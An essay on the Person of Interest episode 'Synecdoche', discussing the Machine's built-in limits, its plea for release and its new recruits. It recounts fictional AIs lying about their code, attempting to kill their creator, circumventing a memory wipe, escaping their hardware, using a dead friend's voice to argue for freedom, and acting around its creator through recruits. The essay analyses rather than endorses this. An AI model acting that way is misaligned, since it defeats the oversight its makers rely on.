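# "Synecdoche" (Person of Interest, 2016): the Machine's rules and its new recruits

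## What are the Machine's rules, and why did Finch make them?

"Synecdoche" is the eleventh episode of the fifth and last season of *Person of Interest*, an American science-fiction crime series created by Jonathan Nolan that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. Jacey Heldrich and Joshua Brown wrote the episode, and Tim Matheson directed it. CBS aired it on 7 June 2016 to an estimated 6.36 million viewers, about 5 per cent fewer than the week before. Recordings watched within seven days brought the figure to 8.89 million. A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, or the whole for a part.

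After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds the Machine, an AI for the US government that uses phone calls, emails and camera feeds to work out who is about to be involved in a deadly crime. Threats to national security count as "relevant" and go to the government, which ignores ordinary murders as "irrelevant". "They wouldn't act, so I decided I would," Finch explains in the first season's opening narration, which IMDb reproduces.

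Finch needs other people's help to act. John Reese (Jim Caviezel) is a former CIA officer, and Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) is a former government assassin who handled relevant cases without knowing where they came from. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a formerly corrupt New York detective. Root (Amy Acker), a hacker, enters the story by kidnapping Finch and becomes the person the Machine talks to most directly. Nathan Ingram (Brett Cullen), Finch's business partner, died before the first episode and appears in flashbacks, usually disagreeing with Finch about the Machine.

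A second AI, Samaritan, appears from the third season on. Arthur Claypool, who studied with Finch at MIT, began building it at the National Security Agency, but Congress cancelled the project when the Machine was ready first. John Greer, a former British spy who runs the private intelligence firm Decima Technologies, later switched it on. Samaritan has none of the limits Finch put on the Machine. It rigs elections and has people killed, and Finch's team lives under false names to hide from it.

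In "Synecdoche", the Machine sends Reese, Shaw and Fusco the President's Social Security number. They go to Washington to protect him and find that the Machine has a second team. Meanwhile, Finch drives to Texas, accompanied only by the Machine, and steals ICE-9, a computer virus that could destroy Samaritan. On the road, the Machine asks him to lift the limits he built into it.

### The limits, one at a time

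The fullest account of those limits is Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan-written entry that ties each of them to particular episodes.

The best-known rule is that the Machine gives out a number and almost nothing else. For relevant cases, it slips a Social Security number into an FBI or NSA report without revealing the source. For irrelevant ones, it rings a payphone and recites coded book titles and authors' initials, which Finch converts into a number using library shelf marks. He learns neither what the crime will be nor whether the person is its victim or its perpetrator. Finch made this rule to prevent abuse, since an official who receives only a number cannot browse a stranger's life or order the Machine to look into an opponent's. But people then have to work out the rest, and sometimes they get it wrong. In the third-season episode "4C", government agents receive a man's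 number and assume that the danger is the embarrassing testimony he might give. The Machine had foreseen an assassin bringing down the airliner he was on, and the Machine itself had to get Reese onto the plane.

Finch also refused to build any form of remote access because he feared a hacker would use it to take control. Anyone who wants to alter the Machine must have physical access to its hardware. The rule shuts out Finch too, so the Machine has to repair and update itself. The one exception is an emergency procedure. If a cyber-attack causes a catastrophic crash, the Machine calls a payphone in the New York Public Library, and whoever answers has full access for 24 hours. This exception proved to be the weak point, because Greer's people obtained a virus meant to cause such a crash and planned to be there when the phone rang.

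Every midnight the Machine deletes the irrelevant list. Ingram could not accept this. In July 2009, the day before the Machine moved from their company to its government site, he secretly added a back door called "Contingency" that let him see the irrelevant numbers, and he began trying to save people on his own. Finch found out in September 2010, confronted Ingram, insisted that they should not play God, and suspended the back door. Thirteen days later a bomb killed Ingram. Finch turned the back door on again and discovered that the Machine had listed his friend as irrelevant. Everything the team does in the series depends on that back door, so Ingram's death had already led Finch to half abandon this rule before the first episode.

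At the same hour, the Machine erases its own memory. It restores itself 1.618 seconds later, keeping its core code and the relevant numbers. The characters argue about this limit more than any other. The nightly erasure protects the public from the Machine itself, while providing only a number and sealing the system protect the public from people who might use the Machine.

Finch's last limit is on what the Machine does for him. In the flashbacks of "The Contingency", set in 2003, he is training the Machine at a casino in Atlantic City when it saves him from a hit-and-run. It later steers him towards Grace Hendricks, who becomes his fiancée. Finch then restricts such help, though exactly what he forbids is unclear, and the Machine protects him again in later seasons. His likeliest reason is that putting him first would contradict a chess lesson he gives the Machine in "If-Then-Else". As Person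 of Interest Wiki summarises it, he teaches the Machine that chess is a poor model of the world because no person is worth more than another.

### Forty-three versions

"Prophets", from the fourth season, shows where the fear came from. Its flashbacks, set between October and December 2001, show three early versions of the Machine, each on what it believes is its first day.

Finch gives the first version a survival problem about two people, Alice and Bob, and it answers that Bob should leave Alice. That makes him look more closely, and he finds a line of code he did not write. When he asks who added it, the system replies that he did. He shuts it down. In November another version locks Ingram out, tries to get into his laptop to reach the outside world and ignores Finch's commands, so he pulls the plug. On New Year's Eve a third, which Finch has refused to let out, overheats a server to start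 a fire that would set off the room's fire-suppression gas and suffocate him. He destroys it with a hammer. The version that becomes the Machine runs for the first time the next day.

Accounts differ on how Finch finally got a safe system. Person of Interest Wiki says that one of 43 versions "learned to care". TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* quotes a much darker account from Finch himself. He tells Root that only one of the 43 did not try to trick or kill him, and adds, "I could only bring it to heel by crippling it."

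If the last version learned to care, the limits are a precaution on a system that was already safe, and lifting them might do little harm. But if the limits were what kept people alive, lifting them removes that protection. The series gives support for the first, kinder reading. After the fire Finch tells Ingram that he must show the next version how to care, and the years of lessons that follow look like an attempt to do that. The dates also support it, since Finch wrote the nightly erasure in August 2006, more than four years after the last version first ran and about eighteen months after the government began acting on its numbers. By then it had saved his life. But the first version had lied to him about its own code, which gave him some reason not to take good behaviour as proof of good intentions.

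### The argument of 2006

The immediate cause of the erasure was a small kindness from the Machine. In flashbacks in "B.S.O.D.", the fifth-season premiere, it asks Finch whether he has been drinking green tea, then reminds him that it is the twenty-fifth anniversary of his father's death. This alarms Finch, who thinks a surveillance system should not behave like a friend and worries about what an AI would do if it came to see humans as a threat. He tells Ingram that letting it evolve past what he had coded is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

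Ingram thinks the erasure is cruel. "Memories make us who we are," he answers, and according to TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 1*, he also argues that the Machine can do good. The first objection is about what Finch owes the Machine, and it holds only if the Machine is someone who can be wronged. The second would hold even if the Machine were only a tool, since a tool that forgets everything each night may be less useful.

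The Machine notices the code while Finch is writing it and raises the second objection on its own behalf. It asks, "how will I learn from my mistakes?" in the dialogue sunbunny (2016) transcribed for a review. It also asks how it will remember him. Finch runs the code anyway. At midnight he begs the Machine to say something. It says hello and asks whether he is its administrator. He immediately regrets what he has done, then goes back to defending it.

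Ingram and Finch both think that memory would let the Machine grow into something more than Finch designed, though neither can say what. Ingram therefore wants to leave its memory alone, while Finch wants to wipe it to prevent that growth.

Jonathan Nolan's view was closer to Ingram's. At Comic-Con in 2013, as reported in Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, he said that Finch had made a life but "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing", and that growth is a defining part of life on Earth. Nolan was promoting a third season whose theme he said was freedom, so the remark is good evidence of what the writers intended but weaker evidence that Finch was wrong. Nolan also did not oppose every limit. He said Finch locked the AI away because he foresaw the problems of mass surveillance and saw this as the solution.

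### How the rules came undone

The nightly erasure was the first rule to fail, though nobody had changed its code. In "Zero Day", near the end of the second season, Finch and Root break into a company whose staff type strings of characters that mean nothing to them. The Machine founded the company under the name of an invented executive, Ernest Thornhill. Each night, before the deletion, it prints out its memories in encrypted form, and the next day the typists enter them again. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* describes Root's horror when Finch explains why the typists are necessary. "You killed it every night," she tells him. The Thornhill alias dates only from November 2012, two days after the virus entered the government's network, so the scheme may have begun as a defence against the virus as much as against Finch. Either way, the Machine obeyed Finch's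 rule about what it could store, but preserved its memories by keeping them outside its own system.

The virus then forced the crash, and the emergency call came. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024), a viewers' discussion of the season finale "God Mode", describes Finch splitting the call between two payphones in the library, so that Root and Reese each get access. Both pairs race to the nuclear site at Hanford, in Washington State, where the government keeps the hardware, but the room is empty. Finch explains that he had planted code that would free the Machine to protect itself if someone attacked it, and that it will now decide for itself whether to keep sending numbers. It continues to send them to both him and the government. The Machine had moved into the national power grid piece by piece over five weeks, by posing as a senior official and confirming its own removal order. Since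 the two pairs reach Hanford within two days of the crash, most of that move must have happened before the crash, and so before Finch's code is supposed to have freed the Machine.

It is uncertain how many of the old limits survived. The payphone calls continued, but the Machine clearly regained its memory. In "Prophets", more than a year later, Finch complains to Root that the Machine he once kept "in chains, bereft of voice or memory" now has both, and says this terrifies him.

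Samaritan finds the Machine at the end of the fourth season and drives it out of the grid. The team saves a compressed copy in a briefcase and unpacks it on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles. Finch has sworn not to repeat his mistake of 2006, and he rebuilds the Machine as what the series calls an open system. The team can question it and get direct help, and it keeps its records instead of deleting them each night.

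The open system begins badly. At first it cannot tell faces apart, and TVmaze's *SNAFU Recap* describes it mistaking Root for Fusco. It has recovered its memories but lost its sense of time, so every event seems to be happening today, including the 42 times Finch killed an earlier version. It then classes its friends as threats, attacks Root through the implant in her ear and hires an assassin to shoot Reese. Finch brings it round by showing it the people it has helped to save. The episode supports both sides of the old argument. A Machine with its memory intact came close to murder, much as Finch had feared, but the solution was to put its memories in order. Erasing them again would have destroyed the evidence that changed its mind.

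Finch closes the system again anyway. Accounts of "The Day the World Went Away", the tenth episode of the season and the hundredth of the series, leave it unclear whether he has already done this when the episode opens or is about to. Root has opposed it from the start. She has also given the Machine ways to defend itself against Samaritan, but out of respect for Finch she set them up to require his permission.

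### The day before the road

That episode starts in a café, where Finch is talking to the Machine through a camera. He asks whether his friends will survive, and a waitress interrupts to welcome him back. He denies having been there before, but he had his first date with Grace there. Samaritan has begun to track the team's past habits as well as their present movements. Finch's cover is gone, and the Machine's next number is his.

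Carl Elias, a crime boss who has become an ally, hides Finch in a tower block and is killed by a shot to the head while trying to get him away. Greer's men capture Finch because Greer wants him to work on Samaritan. Root and Shaw free him, and Root drives him away while Shaw stays behind to hold off the pursuers. When a sniper fires at Finch, Root shields him and is shot. The police stop the car, take Root to hospital and arrest Finch on a treason charge from 1974.

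In the interview room, Finch addresses Samaritan rather than the federal agent. He says he has kept to his principles for years and the people who trusted him have suffered for it. He now intends to give up those principles and kill Samaritan. A payphone rings on the way to his cell, and he hears Root's voice. Root has died of her wounds, and the speaker is the Machine. Finch had earlier agreed that it could have a voice, and it has chosen hers.

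Finch asks the Machine for help, which seems to be the permission Root's program required. The power fails, the prisoners get out, and Finch disappears among them. Reese and Shaw realise too late that his number had come up because he was a perpetrator this time as well as a victim. He next appears in "Synecdoche", grieving, in a car in Kentucky with the Machine. He has not told the others where he is going.

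## What does the Machine ask of Finch, and what does he decide?

Finch is in Kentucky, fixing his car, when the Machine starts talking to him. It knows the work comforts him, because he and his father used to repair a truck together. According to a viewer's summary on IMDb, a state trooper also stops him there, and the Machine resolves the situation. Finch, who takes his aliases from birds, calls himself Harold Osprey this time.

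For years Finch had mostly received numbers from the Machine by payphone, but now it is a companion he can talk with. One of the three reviewers in Nice Girls TV's *Synecdoche Roundtable Discussion* says that even Root never had such long conversations with it.

### Root's voice

The Machine speaks as Root, whose real name was Samantha Groves, and Finch finds this so painful that he asks it to stop. It tries the voice of his sixth-grade Earth science teacher, which is no better. Finch tells the Machine that he does not expect it to understand the loss of Miss Groves. It answers that it does, because it loved her, and that he taught it how to love. When Finch denies this, it replies, "You taught me to see everything, see everyone," in the dialogue transcribed in TV Tropes' *Synecdoche*. It sees thousands of versions of each person, including what they could become, and it asks what love is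 "if not being seen".

This definition of love is incomplete, since Samaritan also sees everyone and has people killed. The Machine gives a better answer when Finch asks why it chose Root out of all those people. Root was capable of terrible things, it says, but she chose to do good, or at least she did after she found Finch. The same description could apply to the Machine, which is about to ask Finch for more power.

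Then it describes its grief. "I watched her die 12,483 times in the seconds before she expired," it says, adding that it could not save her but kept trying. The deaths were simulations, and the fourth-season episode "If-Then-Else" shows how they work. When Samaritan's agents trap the team, the Machine plays out a plan in a fraction of a second, discards it if it ends badly, and starts again from the present with another. The critic Abigail Nussbaum argues in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* that the Machine lives through every option it rejects and feels the loss each time.

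The number shows how hard the Machine looked for a way to save Root, but not whether the search hurt. A chess program also works through thousands of lost positions, and nobody thinks it mourns them. Finch can't check whether the Machine grieves, and the Machine tells him as much when it says that he cannot conceive of its grief because he cannot experience it in the same way. That would be true if the grief were real but alien, and it would also be a useful thing to say if the Machine felt no grief.

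The Machine rates its approximation of Root as 99.6 per cent accurate and says this comforts it. Root would probably have approved, since in the previous episode she told Finch that the Machine has to know people to predict them, and knows the ones it watches most so well that the dead are "still in there". Reviewers had more reservations. Alyssa Berkowitz (2016), in The Workprint's *"Synecdoche" Review*, hears a calmer, softer, almost childlike speaker without Root's enthusiasm, and concludes that the Machine is not Root. Sunbunny thought the conversations had very little charisma and that hearing Amy Acker every week made Root's death feel less real. The reviewer in Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) had feared the voice would be disrespectful, but came to accept it as a tribute once the Machine said it loved Root.

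### A safe refrigerant

Finch and the Machine talk about pain in a diner further along the road. As a penance, Finch has refused more surgery that could have made his spinal injury much easier to live with. "Pain tethers me to the world," he says in the exchange LaToya Ferguson quotes in The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest says goodbye to the numbers and hello to the end*. He tells the Machine that all his crimes have gone unpunished, "Even you." The Machine asks whether he considers it a crime, and he says, "Perhaps." When it objects that it was created to do good, he answers that intentions "can be a fickle business".

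His example is Thomas Midgley, the American chemist behind Freon. Early refrigerators used dangerous chemicals, and Midgley wanted a safe replacement. Freon was stable, did not burn, and saved lives, but it also turned out to be a main cause of damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Midgley died in 1944, thirty years before chemists first warned of this.

Freon is a good answer to the Machine's appeal to the purpose behind its creation. Freon's inventor meant well, and it did exactly what he wanted, but it also caused harm in a way that nobody was watching for. So a good purpose, even with a good record of fulfilling it, is weak evidence of what else a powerful invention will do once it is everywhere.

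But the comparison shows only that the Machine could do harm despite its purpose, not that it does. Unlike a refrigerant, which can't notice its effect on the sky, the Machine watches the whole world and can tell Finch when something is going wrong, as it will before the journey is over.

Finch has also picked Freon, the more innocent of Midgley's two famous inventions. The other was leaded petrol, and John Lienhard (1992) considers both in a University of Houston radio essay assessing Midgley's life. People already knew that lead was poisonous when Midgley put it into petrol, but nobody yet knew that Freon damaged the ozone layer. Finch's comparison is therefore a fairly gentle confession that he did harm he could not have foreseen.

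### The plea

According to Berkowitz, the Machine tells Finch that it could help more people as an open system. When he ignores this, it asks him to think of everything it has to see to identify the numbers. Millions of people are "caught in cycles of anger and violence", and it can only watch as they repeat their mistakes. "I could help so many and yet you shackle me," it says.

Put as an argument, the plea runs like this:

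1. Finch built the Machine to help people.
2. To find the numbers, it has to watch millions of people hurt one another.
3. Finch's limits prevent it from changing this.
4. Without the limits, it could help many more people.
5. The limits therefore defeat its purpose, and Finch should remove them.

The premise that Finch built the Machine to help people describes what he came to want better than what he first made. He built it to find terrorists, and Ingram was the first to use it to help anyone else. In the series finale, the Machine gives a narrower purpose, telling Finch that he built it to predict people. If that were its whole purpose, the limits would hardly interfere with it. But in the episode after "Synecdoche", Finch tells Samaritan that the Machine's purpose has always been to save and protect humanity, so the premise is safe enough between him and the Machine.

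The Machine watches people hurt one another, but the effect on it is less certain. Nussbaum, writing about the series as a whole, thinks that the Machine can suffer, that Finch's controls are terrible abuses, and that part of its pain comes from having to observe human cruelty with so few tools to prevent it. If she is right, the plea contains two separate arguments for release: the Machine could save people, and it is suffering itself. Its suffering would give Finch a reason to act, but not necessarily to release it, because someone can suffer badly in confinement and still be dangerous to let out.

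The Machine's claim to be powerless is the hardest to accept, because it has just broken Finch out of custody and has agents at work in Washington while he drives. Its complaint that it has been unable to bring about "real change" is more convincing. TV Tropes takes this to mean that it can prevent a few murders but not the self-destructive behaviour that leads to them. This reading has some merit, since a team that intervenes shortly before each murder will always have more murders to prevent.

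To stop the anger itself, however, the Machine would have to intervene in people's lives long before any of them planned a crime, and probably without telling them. Samaritan already does this kind of thing. But the Machine cares what happens to the people it watches, while Samaritan treats them as expendable, so TV Tropes overstates the likeness when it says that freeing the Machine would make it "just like Samaritan" and that Finch seems to know it. Nussbaum adds that Samaritan wants to put human life in order, while the Machine accepts that it is messy. If the Machine set out to end humanity's cycles of violence, though, it would be accepting much less of that messiness.

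An open Machine could quite possibly help many more people. The evidence from earlier in the season is mixed, because the open Machine hired an assassin to kill Reese before it recovered and became useful. The Freon example applies most strongly to this claim, because the Machine is promising good results from a power it has hardly used.

Even if Finch granted all of this, he would not have to remove the limits. He made them to protect people from the Machine and from anyone who might misuse it. A safeguard usually has drawbacks, but they alone don't justify removing it. He could also try a smaller change, such as lifting one limit for a while to see what happened.

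TV Tropes compares the scene to the AI-box experiment, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002. One person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another person, using only text, to let it out. The comparison makes the road trip seem rather sinister, because the Machine talks to a grieving man in his dead friend's voice, tells him that it loved her and that he taught it to love, and then asks for its freedom.

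Berkowitz interprets the conversation as a child trying to tell a parent what its work is doing to it, while the parent worries about his legacy. "How did this become about you Harold?" she asks. An honest Machine and a manipulative one could say the same things, so its behaviour is a better guide to its motives. It gave up Root's voice when Finch asked, and it keeps helping him and arguing with him whether or not he has given it what it wanted. A patient manipulator might do the same, but on balance this behaviour favours Berkowitz's reading.

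### "A different tactic"

Finch seems at first to give in. "I wanted to keep you safe," he says. "But you're right." He adds that he has long intended nothing but good, and that it has not got them very far. "Perhaps it's time for a different tactic," he says.

Keeping the Machine safe explains some of the limits, since sealed hardware is harder to attack and a quiet Machine is harder for Samaritan to find. But it does not explain the nightly erasure, which Finch defended to Ingram as protection for humanity. The rest of Finch's reply is about his own good intentions and how little they have achieved. Berkowitz's complaint is fair here, because Finch tells the Machine that it is right and then announces a change only in his own behaviour. Ricky Church (2016), in *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 11 Review*, is more forgiving. He sees Finch as largely shut down by grief, which the Machine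 is trying to relieve.

It is uncertain whether Finch also opens the system. TVR Roundup's *Synecdoche, 5x11* (2016) suggests that he does, calling the Machine "unshackled" and raising the question of whether he will close it again once Samaritan is gone. The Machine's behavior supports this reading, since it now talks to Finch constantly and clears obstacles out of his way. Person of Interest Wiki likens his position to a permanent "God Mode", the series' name for the full access the old emergency call gave.

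However, the Machine had much of that freedom before the plea. It broke Finch out of custody at his request before they reached Kentucky, and that request may have switched on Root's self-defence program. The wiki's editors record Finch closing the system in the previous episode and don't mention it being reopened. TV Tropes' contributors are inconsistent, describing the Machine as fettered when it makes the plea and as unfettered a few scenes later.

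In the next episode, according to TVmaze's *.exe Recap*, Finch tells Greer that he will never cede control to the AIs. Greer takes this to mean that Finch has not trusted the Machine with the virus's password. Greer seems to be right about Finch but wrong to assume that the Machine lacks the password, which it has worked out for itself. Most of the evidence suggests that Finch changes his own conduct and does not revisit the question of the system, though the recaps may omit a scene in which he does.

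Finch does give the Machine one clear permission. At the end of the episode, he admits that he misses Root's voice and says the Machine can keep using it. "Aw, Harry, you sure know how to make a girl feel special," it answers, and he smiles very slightly.

### ICE-9 and the transplant list

The new tactic takes Finch to San Antonio to steal ICE-9, a virus kept in a secret US Cyber Command facility inside an air force base. The name comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which ice-nine is a form of ice that freezes any water it touches and eventually freezes the oceans. The Machine sets off a red alert and turns the soldiers against one another, and Finch walks through the confusion to the virus.

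The Machine agrees that ICE-9 could bring Samaritan down, but TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* quotes it as warning of "devastating consequences" for the rest of the world. Finch freezes for a second, then says there is no other choice.

Finch and the Machine have changed places since their conversation on the road, when he worried about what a well-meant invention might do to the world and the Machine talked about the good it could achieve. His argument about Freon applies even more strongly to ICE-9, because Midgley had no warning about the ozone layer and Finch has just been warned about ICE-9. A closer comparison is Midgley's leaded petrol, which Finch did not mention. He could reply that Samaritan is already killing people and that waiting also does harm. That is a serious point, but it is also an appeal to good intentions, and when the Machine made one in the diner, Finch answered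 with the example of Freon.

A guard, whom Berkowitz names as Terrence Johnson, stops Finch on his way out. Johnson's daughter is waiting for a heart transplant. Finch tells him that she will go to the top of the list if he stands aside, but that otherwise she will go to the bottom and be dead within five weeks. Johnson lets him go.

Berkowitz mentions only the threat, which she calls "lower than low". Ferguson also describes the offer, which is not much better. Donor hearts are scarce, so moving one child to the top of the list means that everyone who was ahead of her waits longer, and one of them may die. Finch once taught the Machine that no person is worth more than another, but here he is prepared to reorder a transplant list to get through a door.

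Ferguson finds this completely out of character for Finch. She thinks he gives up his sense of humanity, "or at least betrays" it, just as the Machine is showing a better understanding of people than most humans have. She also contrasts him with Shaw, who mourns Root by doing what Root would have wanted, while Finch seeks revenge. Finch reminds Mark Oshiro (Mark Watches, 2018) of Root in her earlier days, when she threatened and manipulated people to get her way.

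A reader commenting under Berkowitz's review disagrees with this kind of shock, arguing that Finch's moral code was always complicated and that the show has lately pretended he would never do anything bad. The reader has a point, since for years Finch let the Machine delete the names of people about to be murdered and defended this to Ingram as responsible. But in those days he was refusing to use the Machine's power, and at the base he is using it against a sick child. TV Tropes blames Finch and the Machine together for the threat, which seems right, because Finch could hardly move anyone up or down a transplant list without the Machine.

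## Who are the new recruits, and what can the Machine do through them?

While Finch drives south, Reese and Fusco watch Root's burial from a distance. Her headstone has only a number, 050313, because her name might lead Samaritan to the team. TV Tropes interprets the number as 3 May 2013, the day the Machine first spoke to her directly.

Shaw isn't there. Samaritan once held her prisoner and ran her through simulations, and Berkowitz recalls that she shot herself in more than 7,000 of them rather than kill Root. She now hopes Root's death is another simulation. Reese finds her in the playground where she used to shoot herself, and she runs into the road shouting for Samaritan to come and get her. A car pulls up, but the driver is a courier from the Machine's Thornhill company, bringing her a new identity. Root used to change identities constantly, and the Machine now has Shaw do the same.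 Then a payphone rings with the President's number.

### Shooting at the President

The President is attending a fundraiser in Washington. The Machine has sent Shaw an invitation that admits only one person. Secret Service agents are taking Reese aside when Logan Pierce, a technology billionaire he once saved, gets him in with a $50,000 donation. Pierce is in the news for refusing to give his customers' data to the National Security Agency. Reese notices fresh paint on a brick, prises it out and finds a bomb. He and Shaw clear the kitchen and shut the bomb in a refrigerator to contain the blast. The television screens then show a threat to kill the President the next day unless he cancels his new surveillance programme.

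Reese and Shaw grab a suspicious waiter. Shaw threatens his family and gives him electric shocks, then they let him escape with a tracker on him. He leads them to a house full of surveillance screens. The people there resemble Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group from earlier seasons, but they are amateurs. Shaw sees that one has left the safety on and another hasn't stopped shaking since she raised her gun. Church calls the plot a coup by government insiders, but the only insider the other recaps mention is a Secret Service agent. Ferguson sees the plotters as ordinary "concerned citizens" who are out of their depth.

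The plotters' bomb was a decoy, meant to make the Secret Service add drones to the President's protection so that they could hijack one and use it to kill him. The killing would also show the public how dangerous the surveillance state was. Fusco works out the plan when one of the plotters can't help glancing at the screen that tracks the drone.

Nobody can turn the drone around, so the team has to keep the President away from his car. Reese tells Shaw, who has a rifle, to shoot at him. She misses on purpose, the President stays behind cover, and the drone hits the empty car.

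The Secret Service mistakes Reese and Shaw for assassins. As they try to escape, three of the plotters corner them in a stairwell. Joey Durban, a former soldier whom Reese had run into earlier, shoots all three and gives Reese and Shaw two army uniforms as disguises. Back at the house, Harper Rose poses as a Homeland Security agent to get Fusco away from the police.

### Three former numbers

Durban first appeared in "Mission Creep", the third episode of the series. Home from Afghanistan, he was working as a doorman and robbing banks with a gang of veterans who would not let him leave. He gave money to the family of a soldier who had died after taking his place. The gang's boss planned to kill the whole crew after their last robbery, and killed two of them. Reese got Durban out and gave him money to start again elsewhere with his fiancée.

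Pierce's number came up in the second-season episode "One Percent". His business partner was trying to kill him, and Reese rescued him as the partner's men were about to throw him off a bridge. Pierce had been deliberately disgracing his own company so that it would force him out and he could legally join a competitor. He thanked Reese with a very expensive watch that contained a tracker, because he wanted to know who had rescued him. Finch found the tracker when he stamped on the watch. The Machine decided to monitor Pierce, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *One Percent*, and classed him as a threat to Finch, according to TV Tropes.

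Harper was a con artist posing as a student in the fourth-season episode "Blunt". She had helped steal a gang's money, and the gang kidnapped her boyfriend. She suggested setting rival criminals on the gang, which gave Reese a chance to free the boyfriend. In "Skip", two episodes later, she told Reese that someone called Thornhill had been texting her.

Sunbunny calls the new team a mirror image of the old one. Pierce is another eccentric billionaire who is good with computers, Durban is another soldier who needed a mission, and Harper changes identities as easily as Root did. The practical explanation on TV Tropes is that the Machine had spent years watching a team like this succeed.

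The second team's number was Reese's. Person of Interest Wiki's *Persons of Interest* lists him as John Riley, the police detective he pretends to be. Throughout the episode he had felt, correctly, that someone was watching him. The recruits had to work out whether he was a victim or a perpetrator, and Pierce jokes that this was too easy to predict. Reese was a bit of both, since he was in danger and had told a colleague to shoot at the President. The Nerdophiles reviewer takes the twist as the Machine's reminder to its rescuers that "they deserve to be saved too".

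But the secrecy made Pierce the prime suspect in the bombing, because nobody had told Reese that Pierce was on his side. The Machine could have cleared this up in a sentence, and it was talking freely to Finch at the time.

### An irrelevant President

After the rescue, Shaw wonders why her old unit, the Intelligence Support Activity (ISA), did nothing to protect the President. Samaritan now identifies relevant threats for the government, and she concludes that Samaritan no longer considers the President relevant.

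Samaritan had stopped doing the job the government switched it on to do. The payphone call alone would not prove this, because the Machine has been giving relevant numbers to Finch's team ever since the government cut its link with the Machine, and it still labels the President "Relevant-One". The better evidence is that the ISA stayed away even after the plotters had announced their plans on television, which Samaritan could hardly have missed. Perhaps Samaritan wanted the President dead, and Oshiro is certain that it would have found a way to exploit the assassination. Or perhaps it didn't care. A reader commenting on Berkowitz's review points out that Samaritan runs the world now and the whole government is irrelevant to it.

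At the start of the episode, Shaw has no interest in ordinary rescues. Nice Girls TV quotes her telling Reese, "I am done helping little old ladies cross the street." But a rescue convinces her that the world around her is real and that Samaritan is willing to let it fall apart. If Samaritan wants to bring down the world, she says, "I'm sure as hell not gonna make it easy for it." She adds that this is what Root would have wanted. Matt Fowler, reviewing the episode for IGN, thought she needed the jolt because she had occasionally sided with Samaritan's tactics.

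### A love letter

Fowler gave the episode 8.5 out of 10 and cheered for "Team Facsimile", while TV Fanatic gave it 4.3 out of 5. Ferguson gave it a B+ and called it a love letter to the fans, though she thought this almost unfair because the whole series had arguably been one. She liked the second team because it shows the first team that their work matters and that others will continue it if the first team fails.

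The President's story was less popular. Telltale TV found the plot unremarkable, and one of the Nice Girls TV reviewers was tired of anti-surveillance groups. Sunbunny enjoyed the episode but felt uneasy about that, because the series had mourned Joss Carter, a detective on the team who died in the third season, over several episodes, whereas Root gets a burial and then a caper. One of sunbunny's readers was glad of the break. The criticism is fair for the Washington half, but Finch's half contains little except grief.

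Reviewers also interpreted the title in different ways. Sunbunny thought of "all hands on deck", where "hands" means sailors, because the episode calls on everyone available. TVR Roundup gives the example of "the White House" standing for the presidency, which suits a story about an unnamed President. The title could also refer to Finch's team as the part and the Machine's network as the whole. For almost five seasons, viewers had good reason to think that a few people in New York were the Machine's only helpers. In the last Washington scene, Fusco asks how many more of them there are, and Pierce replies, "Could be none, could be many."

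### Working through people

So even the recruits don't know how big the network is. Probably only the Machine does, and in the same episode it tells Finch that it can only watch.

TVR Roundup says the Machine's new freedom lets it recruit as openly as Samaritan. But Harper was getting texts from Thornhill in the fourth season, before Finch built the open system and long before the Machine asked him to lift its limits. The Machine had already found a way to do more good while Finch still expected little from it except numbers.

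The new recruits weaken the Machine's claim to be powerless. A second team mostly stops more murders, which Harper defends by saying it is short-sighted to think murder happens only in New York. The recruits' own lives better answer the Machine's complaint that it cannot bring about real change. Durban used to rob banks and Harper used to steal, and both now protect strangers. There are only three recruits, not millions, and Durban's change began when Reese gave him a way out, but their example suggests that the Machine can help people change without controlling them.

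Recruits also let the Machine bypass Finch. He has not told his friends where he is going, but before the two teams part, Pierce gives Reese a lead on him. Accounts differ on whether this is Finch's number or a clue to his whereabouts, but it presumably came from the Machine, which is travelling with him. His friends may be right to go after him, but Finch had no say in it. Limits on the Machine's own system do little to restrain it if it can ask people to act for it.

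One of the Nice Girls TV reviewers says that the Machine is now "recruiting just like Samaritan". Its recruits are most like Samaritan's in what they know. Oshiro was delighted that Pierce, Durban and Harper knew exactly what they were doing. Sunbunny wondered how they could have found out, since the Machine got its voice only an episode earlier. The Machine could have told them by text, but it is less clear how it convinced them that an AI was writing.

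Others who worked for the Machine knew much less. The staff of Thornhill Utilities, another of its companies, attached boxes to the power grid without being allowed to look inside. One of them looked and then disappeared, according to the Person of Interest Wiki. Some of Samaritan's people do understand what they work for, including Greer, who serves it by choice.

Refusing Samaritan is much more dangerous than refusing the Machine. Greer staged a terrorist attack to test the loyalty of Control, the official who oversaw Samaritan for the government. She ended up with a bag over her head, and TV Tropes assumes she was killed. The Machine doesn't seem to threaten the second team, but it knows people well enough to choose those who will probably agree. These three have reason to be grateful to Reese, which could make it harder for them to say no. Ferguson thinks it makes sense to recruit former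 numbers because they know what they are fighting for. The work is risky, though, and one of sunbunny's readers worried that the newcomers lack the first team's protection from Samaritan's surveillance.

The second team differs most clearly from Samaritan's recruits in its work. The team gets a number, finds out what is wrong and tries to protect people. Samaritan recruited Jeff Blackwell, an ex-convict looking for a job, and he became the sniper who shot Root. He had also been one of the Machine's numbers, in "SNAFU", but the team dismissed him as harmless. Durban, whom Reese helped, also had a criminal past and needed a way forward, but Samaritan recruited Blackwell before the team helped him.

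### The assassin in "SNAFU"

The Machine also hired a killer while it was confused in the same episode. It gave the team thirty numbers, most of them pointless, and one belonged to Laurie Granger. When Reese investigated her, he discovered that she was an assassin the Machine had sent after him. It was judging him by his work for the CIA and ignoring what he had done since.

The Machine's confusion makes it less to blame, but Reese would still have died if Granger had succeeded. Granger was a professional who could presumably have turned the job down, so a recruit's freedom to refuse is not enough to make an order safe. Explaining the Machine's reasons to her would not have helped much either, because the Machine sincerely believed them and they were wrong.

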